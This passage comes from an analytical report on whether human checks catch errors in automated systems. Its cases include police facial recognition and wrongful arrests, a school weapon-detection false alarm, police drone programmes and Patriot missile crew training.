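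Another person at the end of the process would have helped most on the Vincennes, if that person had checked the aircraft's altitude. In the other cases, the more promising remedies were earlier in the process and under the control of commanders and designers: narrower classification rules, a lower limit on acceptable errors and civilian deaths, or a database that included what analysts already knew. A force that relies on the last operator to make up for flaws in these rules, limits and data expects that person to find mistakes with less time and often less information than the people who made them.

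Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer after a strike. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster. The defence secretary approved the inquiry's findings within seven weeks of the Vincennes disaster, and the public could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data. Nearly nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had not published an account of the failure that commanders elsewhere could use to correct their own procedures.

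## Human checking of police facial recognition and automated alerts

Police forces that use facial recognition nearly always assign someone to check the results, and many tell officers to find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Officers in Britain and the United States have still arrested people who only looked like a suspect. Sometimes nobody looked for other evidence. In other cases, officers compared the faces and got it wrong, which is an easy mistake to make because most people are bad at matching strangers' faces.

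### From a score to a lead

Live and retrospective recognition both produce a similarity score, which measures how alike two facial templates are on a scale that the software's designers chose. The score is not a probability, though it is easy to misread as one, so the threshold of 0.64 at King's Cross did not mean that an alert had a 64% chance of being right. Whether a match is correct also depends on image quality and on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

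In a live deployment, the force chooses the match threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The engagement officer can look at the person and ask questions, which should catch most of the mistakes the operator misses, but some get through. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist picture of his brother, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

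Retrospective searches usually run against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial images, according to POST. Even if the trained user thinks a face on the software's list could be the suspect's, the match is only a lead, and the investigator must look for other evidence because a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

The list can mislead because the suspect may not be in the database. Even if only one face in a million is similar enough to the suspect's for the software to match them, a search of 16.5 million images would turn up about 16 innocent people, all of whom look a lot like the suspect.

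### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 40 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 99% of those 40 and wrongly raises an alert for 0.3% of everyone else. The leading algorithms are about this accurate in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*.

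The software wrongly flags three in every thousand of the 99,960 passers-by who are not on the watchlist, so it produces about 300 false alerts and only 40 correct ones, which means 88% of its alerts are wrong. In general, if *W* wanted people and *N* others pass the camera, and the software flags a share *d* of the wanted people and a share *f* of the others, the share of alerts that are wrong is *f* × *N* / (*f* × *N* + *d* × *W*).

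A human check helps, but perhaps not enough. If an operator rejects 80% of the false alerts and accepts 95% of the correct ones, officers will still stop 60 innocent people and 38 wanted ones. The force could instead raise the threshold until the software wrongly flags only one person in 100,000. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming the software would then recognise 80% of the wanted people.

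| | Innocent people flagged | Wanted people flagged | Share wrong | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no human check | 300 | 40 | 88% | 0 |
| Low threshold, after the operator's check | 60 | 38 | 61% | 2 |
| High threshold, no human check | 1 | 32 | 3% | 8 |

British police seem to work closer to the last row. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, more than 470,000 people walked past the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London. There was one false alert, whereas an error rate of 0.3% would have produced about 1,400. The pilot led to 173 arrests, or about 37 for every 100,000 passers-by.

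The Croydon figure may make the software look more accurate than it is. If the force counted only confirmed false alerts, which require officers to have approached the person, it left out any that operators dismissed on the screen. The public therefore can't tell how many false alerts the operators caught. If they caught very few, approving every alert would have led to about one mistake in six months, and people tend to stop checking a machine that reliable.

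At the same settings, a larger share of alerts will be wrong where fewer wanted people pass the cameras. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments and recorded 26 arrests, about six per 100,000 faces. If six people in 100,000 were on the watchlist, the high threshold in the table would flag about five of them and one person who was not on it, so about one alert in six would be wrong. In Suffolk, police scanned 82,590 faces in August 2026 and made four arrests, two of them during a deployment in which the software raised no alerts.

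### How well people match strangers' faces

People recognise friends and relatives easily, even in poor photographs. Comparing two pictures of a stranger is much harder, and doing it for a living doesn't necessarily help. For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White, Richard Kemp, Rob Jenkins and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job.

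White and other colleagues tested a task closer to a police search in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants saw lists of similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs, and they made mistakes on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day again did about as well as students, while specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. The task was harder than ordinary face matching, probably because the algorithm had already removed the faces that were easy to rule out.

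*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, by Jonathon Phillips, Amy Yates, Ying Hu and colleagues (2018), is the best-known comparison of experts. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs by how sure they were that both showed the same person. Their scores measured how reliably they gave higher ratings to pairs showing the same person than to pairs showing different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

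| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do quicker and less rigorous comparisons | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm (2017) | 0.96 |

Facial examiners could spend up to three months on the test and use their own tools. An operator at a railway station has a few seconds to judge a face in a moving crowd, so the examiners' score shows how accurate skilled people can be in good conditions, not the accuracy police forces usually get.

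Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging those of two examiners, presumably because people and software make different mistakes. Supporters of human oversight often cite this result, but the examiner and the algorithm had rated each pair separately, whereas a police operator sees a face because the algorithm has already picked it. The algorithm's rating then can't help the operator catch its mistake, although a rating from a second algorithm of a different design might.

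Newer studies have examined how people judge faces after seeing the machine's answer. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, told some of their 376 volunteers that a computer or a person had already judged whether two faces matched. These volunteers were as good at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones as people who had no such information. But after being told "same person", they rated the faces as more alike and needed less resemblance to call them a match.

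In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock ran five experiments in which people matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers, and they often failed to correct its mistakes, even when it erred only on pairs that most people judge correctly unaided. A 2024 follow-up with 160 people and a system that was right 95% of the time again found that the average person using the system did worse than the system alone.

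These participants were not trained examiners, so the results don't show that expert review is useless. But they make it hard to defend relying on an ordinary officer, as a safeguard, to compare two pictures after software has reported a match. A better procedure would have the operator rate the pair among several others without knowing which pair the software had matched.

London's Metropolitan Police had a team of super-recognisers, people selected for their ability to recognise faces. Its founder, the former detective Mike Neville, complains that software has pushed it aside. According to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), he obtained figures showing that the force identified 10,431 people from images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025, and that software accounted for only 2,126. The figures don't show that people are better than software, because they omit how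 many images each method was tried on and how many of the identifications were correct. Some officers may also have recognised people they had arrested before.

### What officers skipped

In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that at least 15 American police departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of the departments were breaking their own rules. The reporters summarised their findings in *Arrested by AI* (Online Journalism Awards). Officers often "confirmed" a match by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a set of photographs. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that in most cases they failed to check basic facts, such as alibis, and ignored contrary evidence. Police in St Louis wrongly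 arrested Chris Gatlin, who spent 16 months in detention.

Newer cases follow the same pattern. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles away. Software had listed him as a possible match for a man in grainy footage, and a restaurant employee then chose his photograph. According to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represents him, police did not tell the court that an employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, that Dillon had told them he had never been to the town, or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

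Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a facial recognition match linked her to bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home in Tennessee. She alleges in her lawsuit that no witness, transaction or record connected her to the thefts, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If so, only West Fargo police treated the match as a lead that needed corroboration. Fargo officials have acknowledged errors in the investigation.

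Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to someone the casino had banned, reportedly with "100 percent certainty". Killinger showed a driving licence with his own name and photograph, but the officer suspected that he had conspired with someone at the motor vehicles department to obtain it. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer rang his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. The officer was right to ask for a second opinion, but his sergeant also trusted the software. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

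By September 2026 researchers knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because the Washington Post found that police routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed correct matches.

American courts are beginning to hold that a facial recognition match alone is not enough for an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who, he says, relied only on a match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to give the detective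 immunity at this stage, but did not decide what the detective had done.

In Britain, Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows the weakness of a visual check. A retrospective facial recognition search linked Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, to a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and in January 2026 police held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, but this only repeated the comparison the software had already made. The force told him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. Phoning him to ask where he had been on the day of the burglary might have been a more useful check.

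### A line-up built from a match

Showing photographs to a witness seems to be an independent check on a facial recognition match, because the witness saw the culprit in person. In an ordinary photo line-up, police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as a fingerprint or a tip, and place that person's picture among pictures of "fillers", people known to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, there is no particular reason he would look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

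A facial recognition search removes that protection because the software looks through millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's. If it finds the wrong man, he will probably resemble the culprit far more than the fillers do, and a witness with an imperfect memory may choose him for that reason. The match and the witness's identification may then rest on the same resemblance, although they appear to be two separate pieces of evidence.

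Suppose police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and the witness would pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the probability of guilt to 88%. If the software selects suspects who look so much like the culprit that the witness would pick an innocent one 50% of the time, an identification raises it only to 58%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a confident witness may add almost nothing. After choosing a lookalike, the witness may also remember his face instead of the culprit's.

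The ACLU of Maryland raised this problem after Maryland passed a law in 2024 requiring independently obtained evidence in addition to a match. It urged the state police not to count a line-up as such evidence. Otherwise, officers could satisfy the law with a line-up that repeats the software's mistake.

### Detroit's rules

The strictest American rules came from a lawsuit. Detroit police had wrongly accused Robert Williams of shoplifting after a false match, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out the terms:

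- Police may not hold a line-up on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must sign off.
- A line-up may not use the same photograph that the software found. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, must state how confident they are, and may not learn that software produced a lead.
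- Investigators must record the quality of the original image, and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up in the search.

The last requirement is useful because if the database holds six photographs of a man and the software returned only one, its failure to return the other five gives some reason to doubt the match. The settlement also requires training for all officers and an audit of cases back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

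Detroit's searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. They had also been falling before the settlement, from 136 in 2021. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Detectives may have learned to save the software for cases where it could help, or they may have decided the forms were too much trouble. If the forms deterred them, some crimes may have gone unsolved, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

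### European and British law

The EU's AI Act relies more on the competence of the people who check a system's output. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, which includes police facial recognition, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

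How much the second person helps depends on how "separately" the two people judge the match. If each person misses 30% of false matches for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the second person hardly helps, and the check may be weaker still if the second can see that the first has already agreed. The Act also does not say how accurately someone must match faces to count as competent. A passport officer with 20 years' service would seem well qualified but might still match faces poorly.

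EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception may matter more than the rule, because a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention. Other provisions still forbid police to take a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output, and the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes. Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027.

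Britain has no law specifically for police facial recognition. Forces rely on data protection law, human rights law, common-law powers and their own policies. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court, which ruled on 21 April 2026 that the policy's limits on live recognition were sufficient. By July about 18 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition in some form, up from 13 in March.

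On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law specifically on police facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be allowed to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, and independent testers will have to check it for bias. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The government has yet to write the code of practice that will set detailed standards. The legislation was still only expected in mid-November.

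Retrospective searches need more urgent attention. Police make more than 300,000 a year, and some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, published by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, in November 2026. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure whether a match counts as evidence of identification, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and those who didn't may know even less.

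Few forces would notice if their officers were making mistakes with facial recognition. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its retrospective searches. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more, but 22 sent in incomplete figures or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor. The inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software, but this is only mildly reassuring because the records are so poor.

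### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Weapon-detection software has the same problem with rare events as facial recognition. A school's cameras may record thousands of phones, umbrellas and crisp packets for every gun, so even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts. Schools that use the software therefore rely on people to review each alert.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a weapon detection system made by the American company Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside after football practice with an empty bag of Doritos. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it because they saw that there was no weapon. But the principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers made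 Allen kneel, handcuffed him and found only the bag.

The reviewers checked the alert correctly and in time, but their decision failed as a safeguard because the principal could act on the alert without it. Omnilert expressed regret but said that the system had "functioned as intended", since its purpose was to alert people quickly to a possible weapon. That describes the software fairly, but not the whole arrangement, which ended with police pointing guns at a boy whom the reviewers had already cleared.

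Better eyesight or more training for the reviewers would not have changed the outcome. The school system could have sent alerts to the principal only after the reviewers had confirmed a weapon. Waiting for the review would delay the call to the police when a gun is real, but the delay seems worth accepting if the reviewers need only seconds, as they should for a single picture.

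## Human pilots of police drones and robots

The pilot of a police drone can move the camera, zoom in and keep watching while officers drive to the scene, whereas a security guard who reviews a weapon alert may have only one picture to judge. About 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments were flying drones by late 2024, two and a half times as many as in 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). Almost all of these drones carry cameras and no weapons, but the pilot's judgement can still get someone hurt, because armed officers act on what the pilot tells them.

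### From an emergency call to live video

Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, started the first American "drone as first responder" programme in 2018. According to Chula Vista Police Department (2026), an officer called a teleoperator listens to live emergency calls and can send a drone before a dispatcher has assigned a patrol car. A map marks the caller's location, and the drone takes off from a rooftop and climbs to 200 or 300 feet. Officers on their way can watch the video on their phones and car computers. Some other cities also launch drones after an automated alert, such as one from a gunshot detector.

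Software can now do most of the flying. Skydio, an American drone maker, sells a system that plans a route around buildings, brings the drone home if its battery runs low or it loses its connection, and opens a parachute if the drone goes out of control.

| Stage | What software can do | What the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Call or alert | Play the call and mark the location | Whether to launch |
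| Flight out | Take off, choose a route, avoid obstacles | Whether to pause or descend for a nearby aircraft |
| At the scene | Hold the drone steady and stream video | What to film, what it shows and what to tell officers |
| Return | Fly back, land and recharge | When to leave, and whether to send a replacement |

In Chula Vista, the teleoperator decides alone when to launch a drone, although officers can also request one, according to GovTech. Department policy forbids using drones for general patrol or surveillance. Pilots may not point the camera downwards until the drone is over the location of the call, so that they don't film people's gardens on the way.

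The department's favourite example of a pilot's judgement dates from 2019, when callers reported a man waving a gun. A drone arrived in about 90 seconds, and the teleoperator saw the man light a cigarette with the object. The teleoperator told the officers it was a lighter before they reached the man.

A pilot could make the opposite mistake and tell officers that a phone is a gun. The pilot has usually just heard a frightened caller say "gun", which may make an ambiguous object look more like one. Hearing that two faces matched had a similar effect on volunteers in the face-matching experiments. If drone pilots react the same way, officers will hear two reports of a gun that seem independent, even though the pilot's is partly based on the caller's. Pilots might make fewer of these mistakes if they described what they saw before hearing the details of the call, but they would know less about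 where to look.

### Chula Vista's figures

By 8 May 2026, Chula Vista's police department had flown more than 25,000 drone missions. The department says that a drone was first on the scene 17,170 times, helped in 4,138 arrests and saved patrol officers a trip 4,629 times. It reports an average response time of 97 seconds.

That average covers only the flights on which the drone arrived before the patrol officers, so it probably leaves out many of the slower ones. GovTech's figures for urgent calls in 2024 are a better guide. Drones responded in about three and a half minutes and patrol cars in nearly eight, so drones are still much faster, but not as fast as the headline figure suggests. The number of arrests is also hard to interpret, because officers might have caught many of the same people without a drone.

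Cases where a drone flight replaces an officer's visit deserve more scrutiny than they get. On nearly one mission in five, police decided that no officer needed to come. That must often have been right, for example when the person causing a disturbance had left. But if a pilot sees a quiet house and someone inside is injured, no officer will arrive to find the mistake. The Chula Vista Police Department's figures don't include how many of those callers rang again. Just over half of the flights in its early assessment, *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020), were for disturbances or psychological evaluations, and an overhead camera can't show much of a person's state of mind.

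Critics have concentrated on privacy. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) reports that an analysis by the magazine WIRED found that police had not linked about one in ten flights to an emergency call, and that drones filmed poorer residents more. Police replied that poorer areas make more emergency calls. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* notes that WIRED largely confirmed this explanation and that support for the drones was strongest among lower-income residents. This answers much of the complaint about unequal treatment but doesn't explain the flights with no matching call.

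The department publishes a map and a brief reason for every flight, which is more than many forces do, but readers can't tell from a flight path whether the pilot described the scene correctly. Arturo Castañares, a local newspaper publisher, requested a month of video to check that police were not spying on residents (The Marshall Project, 2023). The city refused, arguing that all the footage was investigative. After four years of litigation, a judge ordered it to release 25 videos (DroneXL, 2025).

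### A licence to fly

American police can choose between two sets of federal rules for each drone flight, according to Skydio's *How to Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Waiver* (2025). Under Part 107, the rules for small drones, a pilot must pass a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as airspace and weather and take refresher training every two years, but does not have to pass a flying test. Under Part 91, the general flight rules, a police force can operate its drones as public aircraft and is then largely responsible for deciding whether its pilots are qualified.

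Chula Vista requires more of its police drone pilots than the federal minimum. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprint of a San Diego Union-Tribune report, reports that pilots apply, are interviewed, take the federal exam and spend a week at a regional training centre. They then train for four hours a month and must fly at least 40 hours a year on first-responder missions. The monthly training may include practice at recognising weapons, but the published requirements don't include a test of whether a pilot can tell a gun from a lighter at 200 feet.

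Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because the pilot can't watch for other aircraft. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) offers police two main versions, each valid for four years. About 87% of applicants choose the first, which generally keeps the drone within 200 feet of the ground or close to a building or other obstacle, where few crewed aircraft fly. The drone needs a flashing light, and the pilot needs a receiver for the position signals that most aircraft broadcast. The second version allows flights up to 400 feet if the force has radar or another approved system that can also detect aircraft that send no signal. Neither version requires an observer on the ground.

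Part 108, a general rule for such flights, would make many of them routine. Officials were still reviewing it on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### One pilot, four drones

The FAA designed its standard police waiver for one pilot flying one drone. In September 2025 the agency allowed a single pilot in Las Vegas to supervise up to four Skydio drones, and in March 2026 it approved the same arrangement for 12 more forces, including New York's and San Francisco's. Player and Stoltz, who handle regulation for Skydio, write in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (2026) that the pilot's job is becoming less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". The pilot sees every drone on one screen and can, with a click, take over any of them or order them all to pause or land.

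In the two police examples given, a pilot sends a fresh drone to replace one whose battery is running low, or sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies itself home. Neither requires the pilot to watch two incidents at once. But a force short of staff will be tempted to use all four drones on separate calls, and the announcement did not include the waivers' conditions, according to DroneXL (2026).

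*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on interfaces for controlling groups of drones, describes fan-out, an estimate of how many drones one person can handle. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone can work after receiving an instruction divided by the time the pilot needs to give one. If a drone flies for three minutes after 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 12. If the pilot must watch a possible gunman continuously, the fan-out is one. A pilot with one drone watching him and three in transit would have to look away for 45 seconds in every three minutes to instruct the others.

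Research on drone deliveries seems more encouraging. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had pilots from the delivery company Wing supervise simulated flights for an hour at a time. The pilots wore sensors that tracked their heart rate, eye movements and other signs of effort. Their workload did not rise significantly when the target number of drones in the air increased from 25–30 to 80–100, even when crewed aircraft approached or the weather turned bad. Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones.

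That claim is too strong. Only six pilots provided data for the condition with the most drones, and all of them did it second, after an hour's practice with fewer. They also mostly watched a map of nearby aircraft, and none had to decide whether a man was armed or describe him to officers over the radio. According to the trade site DroneLife, a NASA working group found that communication affected pilots' workload more than the number of drones did. If so, police work is harder to scale up than parcel delivery, because talking to officers is much of the job.

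ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a review for the FAA, covered about 100 studies of people supervising several drones. None tested real drones on realistic missions in the field, and few measured safety outcomes such as collisions. An FAA official told a 2026 conference that the agency considers police applications case by case and usually allows up to about four drones per pilot, according to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Applicants must show that adding drones doesn't make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. These requirements concern aviation safety, so a force could meet them and still have pilots who miss a weapon because they were looking at another screen.

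### Robots and drones that use force

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police put about a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. This was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. The robot made no decisions, so the responsibility gap that worries philosophers did not arise. The police chief said that any other option would have put officers in grave danger.

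The Dallas killing also raised the question of whether police should kill someone when the weapon's operator is safe. American police may generally use deadly force only against a serious threat to themselves or others. An operator behind a wall can't claim self-defence, so only danger to other people can justify the killing. That argument was strong in Dallas because the man had already killed five officers and was still armed. It would be much weaker if the suspect were alone and surrounded, and police could wait.

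In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots carrying explosives as a last resort, with a senior officer's approval, when lives were at imminent risk. A week later, after protests, the board banned the practice for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Supporters had Dallas in mind, while opponents feared that police would find more and more reasons to use the robots.

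The same year, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for a less lethal drone that could stun an attacker in a school. Its ethics board had already advised against a limited trial with police, and nine of the 12 members resigned. Axon then paused the project.

Another company has since put a similar idea into a school. *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that Florida is the first state to fund and test drones inside school buildings as a defence against gunmen. According to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel planned to install 39 drones in boxes in the corridors of Deltona High School, which has about 1,700 students. When a member of staff presses an alarm, pilots in Austin fly the drones using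 cameras and a detailed map of the school. The drones can distract an attacker with sirens and lights, spray pepper gel or ram the person.

A company that offers drones to stop school shooters says that people, not AI, operate them. According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the operators would first try to talk to a pupil who was carrying a gun but not shooting, and would use force at once against someone who was shooting. In *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, Roebuck (2026) reports that the company will ask police before using force but won't wait for an answer in an emergency. The drones are meant for emergencies, so a private employee in another state may often decide whether to use force.

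The company aims to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and disable him within 60, which leaves that employee 45 seconds to make sure that the target is the attacker. Florida allows some trained school staff to carry guns, so an adult with a pistol in a corridor may be protecting the pupils. Pepper gel wouldn't normally kill a member of staff, but it could stop the only person able to fight back.

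The company has planned for some of this. Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in which one person tracks the threat, another chooses the best camera views, and others talk to police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. A commander, typically with hostage rescue experience, oversees them. This is far more help than a lone police pilot gets, and it gives the team several chances to notice a mistake. But at least half a dozen people must agree on what is happening in less than a minute.

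Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. In demonstrations, the company chooses the start time and nobody is in danger. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach relies on unrealistic assumptions about shootings.

### Whether distance improves judgement

A pilot in no danger can wait for a clearer view, unlike a soldier facing someone in a doorway. Chula Vista's police chief says that drones have prevented many shootings by showing officers whether a weapon was real. Officers who know that a suspect is holding a lighter rather than a gun have less reason to be afraid, so the pilot's safety can improve their decisions too.

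The pilot also sees less than an officer at the scene. An overhead camera may show the top of a man's head but not his face, and the pilot may not hear him say that he is deaf or looking for his dog. Military drone crews face the same limits. Watching for longer can make up for some of this, as in 2019, when the teleoperator only had to watch until the man lit his cigarette. Distance therefore seems most useful when waiting is safe and likely to reveal more. In a school shooting, more people may die while the pilot waits, so the pilot has to act on limited information.

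Keeping the operator safe can also put someone else in more danger. The FAA official told the conference that police forces often describe a waiver as a safety measure when it would move the risk from officers to bystanders. Police might also send an armed robot into a situation where they would otherwise have kept talking. The street trader's death in Kherson showed that operators aren't necessarily careful just because they are safe.

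The evidence that police pilots judge well consists mostly of success stories chosen by police. No published study seems to compare the mistakes of remote pilots with those of officers at the scene. Chula Vista could help fill this gap with records it may already have. An independent auditor could take a random sample of calls about weapons, including calls where no officer was sent, and compare the pilot's radio messages with the drone's video, any body-camera footage and what officers eventually found. The audit could measure how often pilots reported a weapon that wasn't there, how often they missed a real one, and whether either mistake was more common when the pilot had a second drone in the air.

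## Whether competence can be trained and kept

The American directive on autonomous weapons and the EU's AI Act both rely on trained operators, but neither requires proof that they can catch a machine's mistakes or keep that skill. The US Army has been trying for decades to train such operators for its Patriot missile batteries, with mixed results.

### What Patriot crews practised

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls warning the Army in 1992 against relying on the system's automatic mode. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

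The Army's own inquiry blamed part of the problem on "rote drills". Such drills reward a crew for following the correct procedure for whatever the screen shows, but don't teach anyone to check whether the screen is right. Hawley and Mares (2007) explain in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that under time pressure, experienced people usually recognise a pattern, remember what they did last time, and quickly imagine whether it would work again, rather than listing their options and scoring each one. If every missile symbol in training stood for a real missile, a crew has only one pattern to recognise.

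Drills can also leave people ignorant of how the system works. In the second shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or never knew, that a ready launcher would fire at once in automatic mode.

Hawley and Mares recommend training in two stages. Crews first practise normal engagements until they are fluent, and then face ambiguous or false information without warning. Instructors should have done the job recently, and should explain why a decision was wrong. Crews begin to recognise a scenario after about three uses, so instructors need a steady supply of new ones.

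Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. This is a rule of thumb and was not measured on Patriot crews. The practice must also include feedback. An analyst who approves targets in 12-hour shifts could reach 5,000 hours in under two years, but would learn little about catching errors without being told which targets were wrong.

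The Army took some of the advice. It accepted that the system could be wrong, taught crews to question its classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises. It also introduced a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the battery from firing until an operator consents. But courses got only slightly longer, and the Army kept moving people to new jobs before they were proficient. Crews in later software tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

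Hawley's team also tested a course based on repeated practice with feedback on soldiers from an operational unit, with positive results. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army then let units acquire the training equipment but did little about the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

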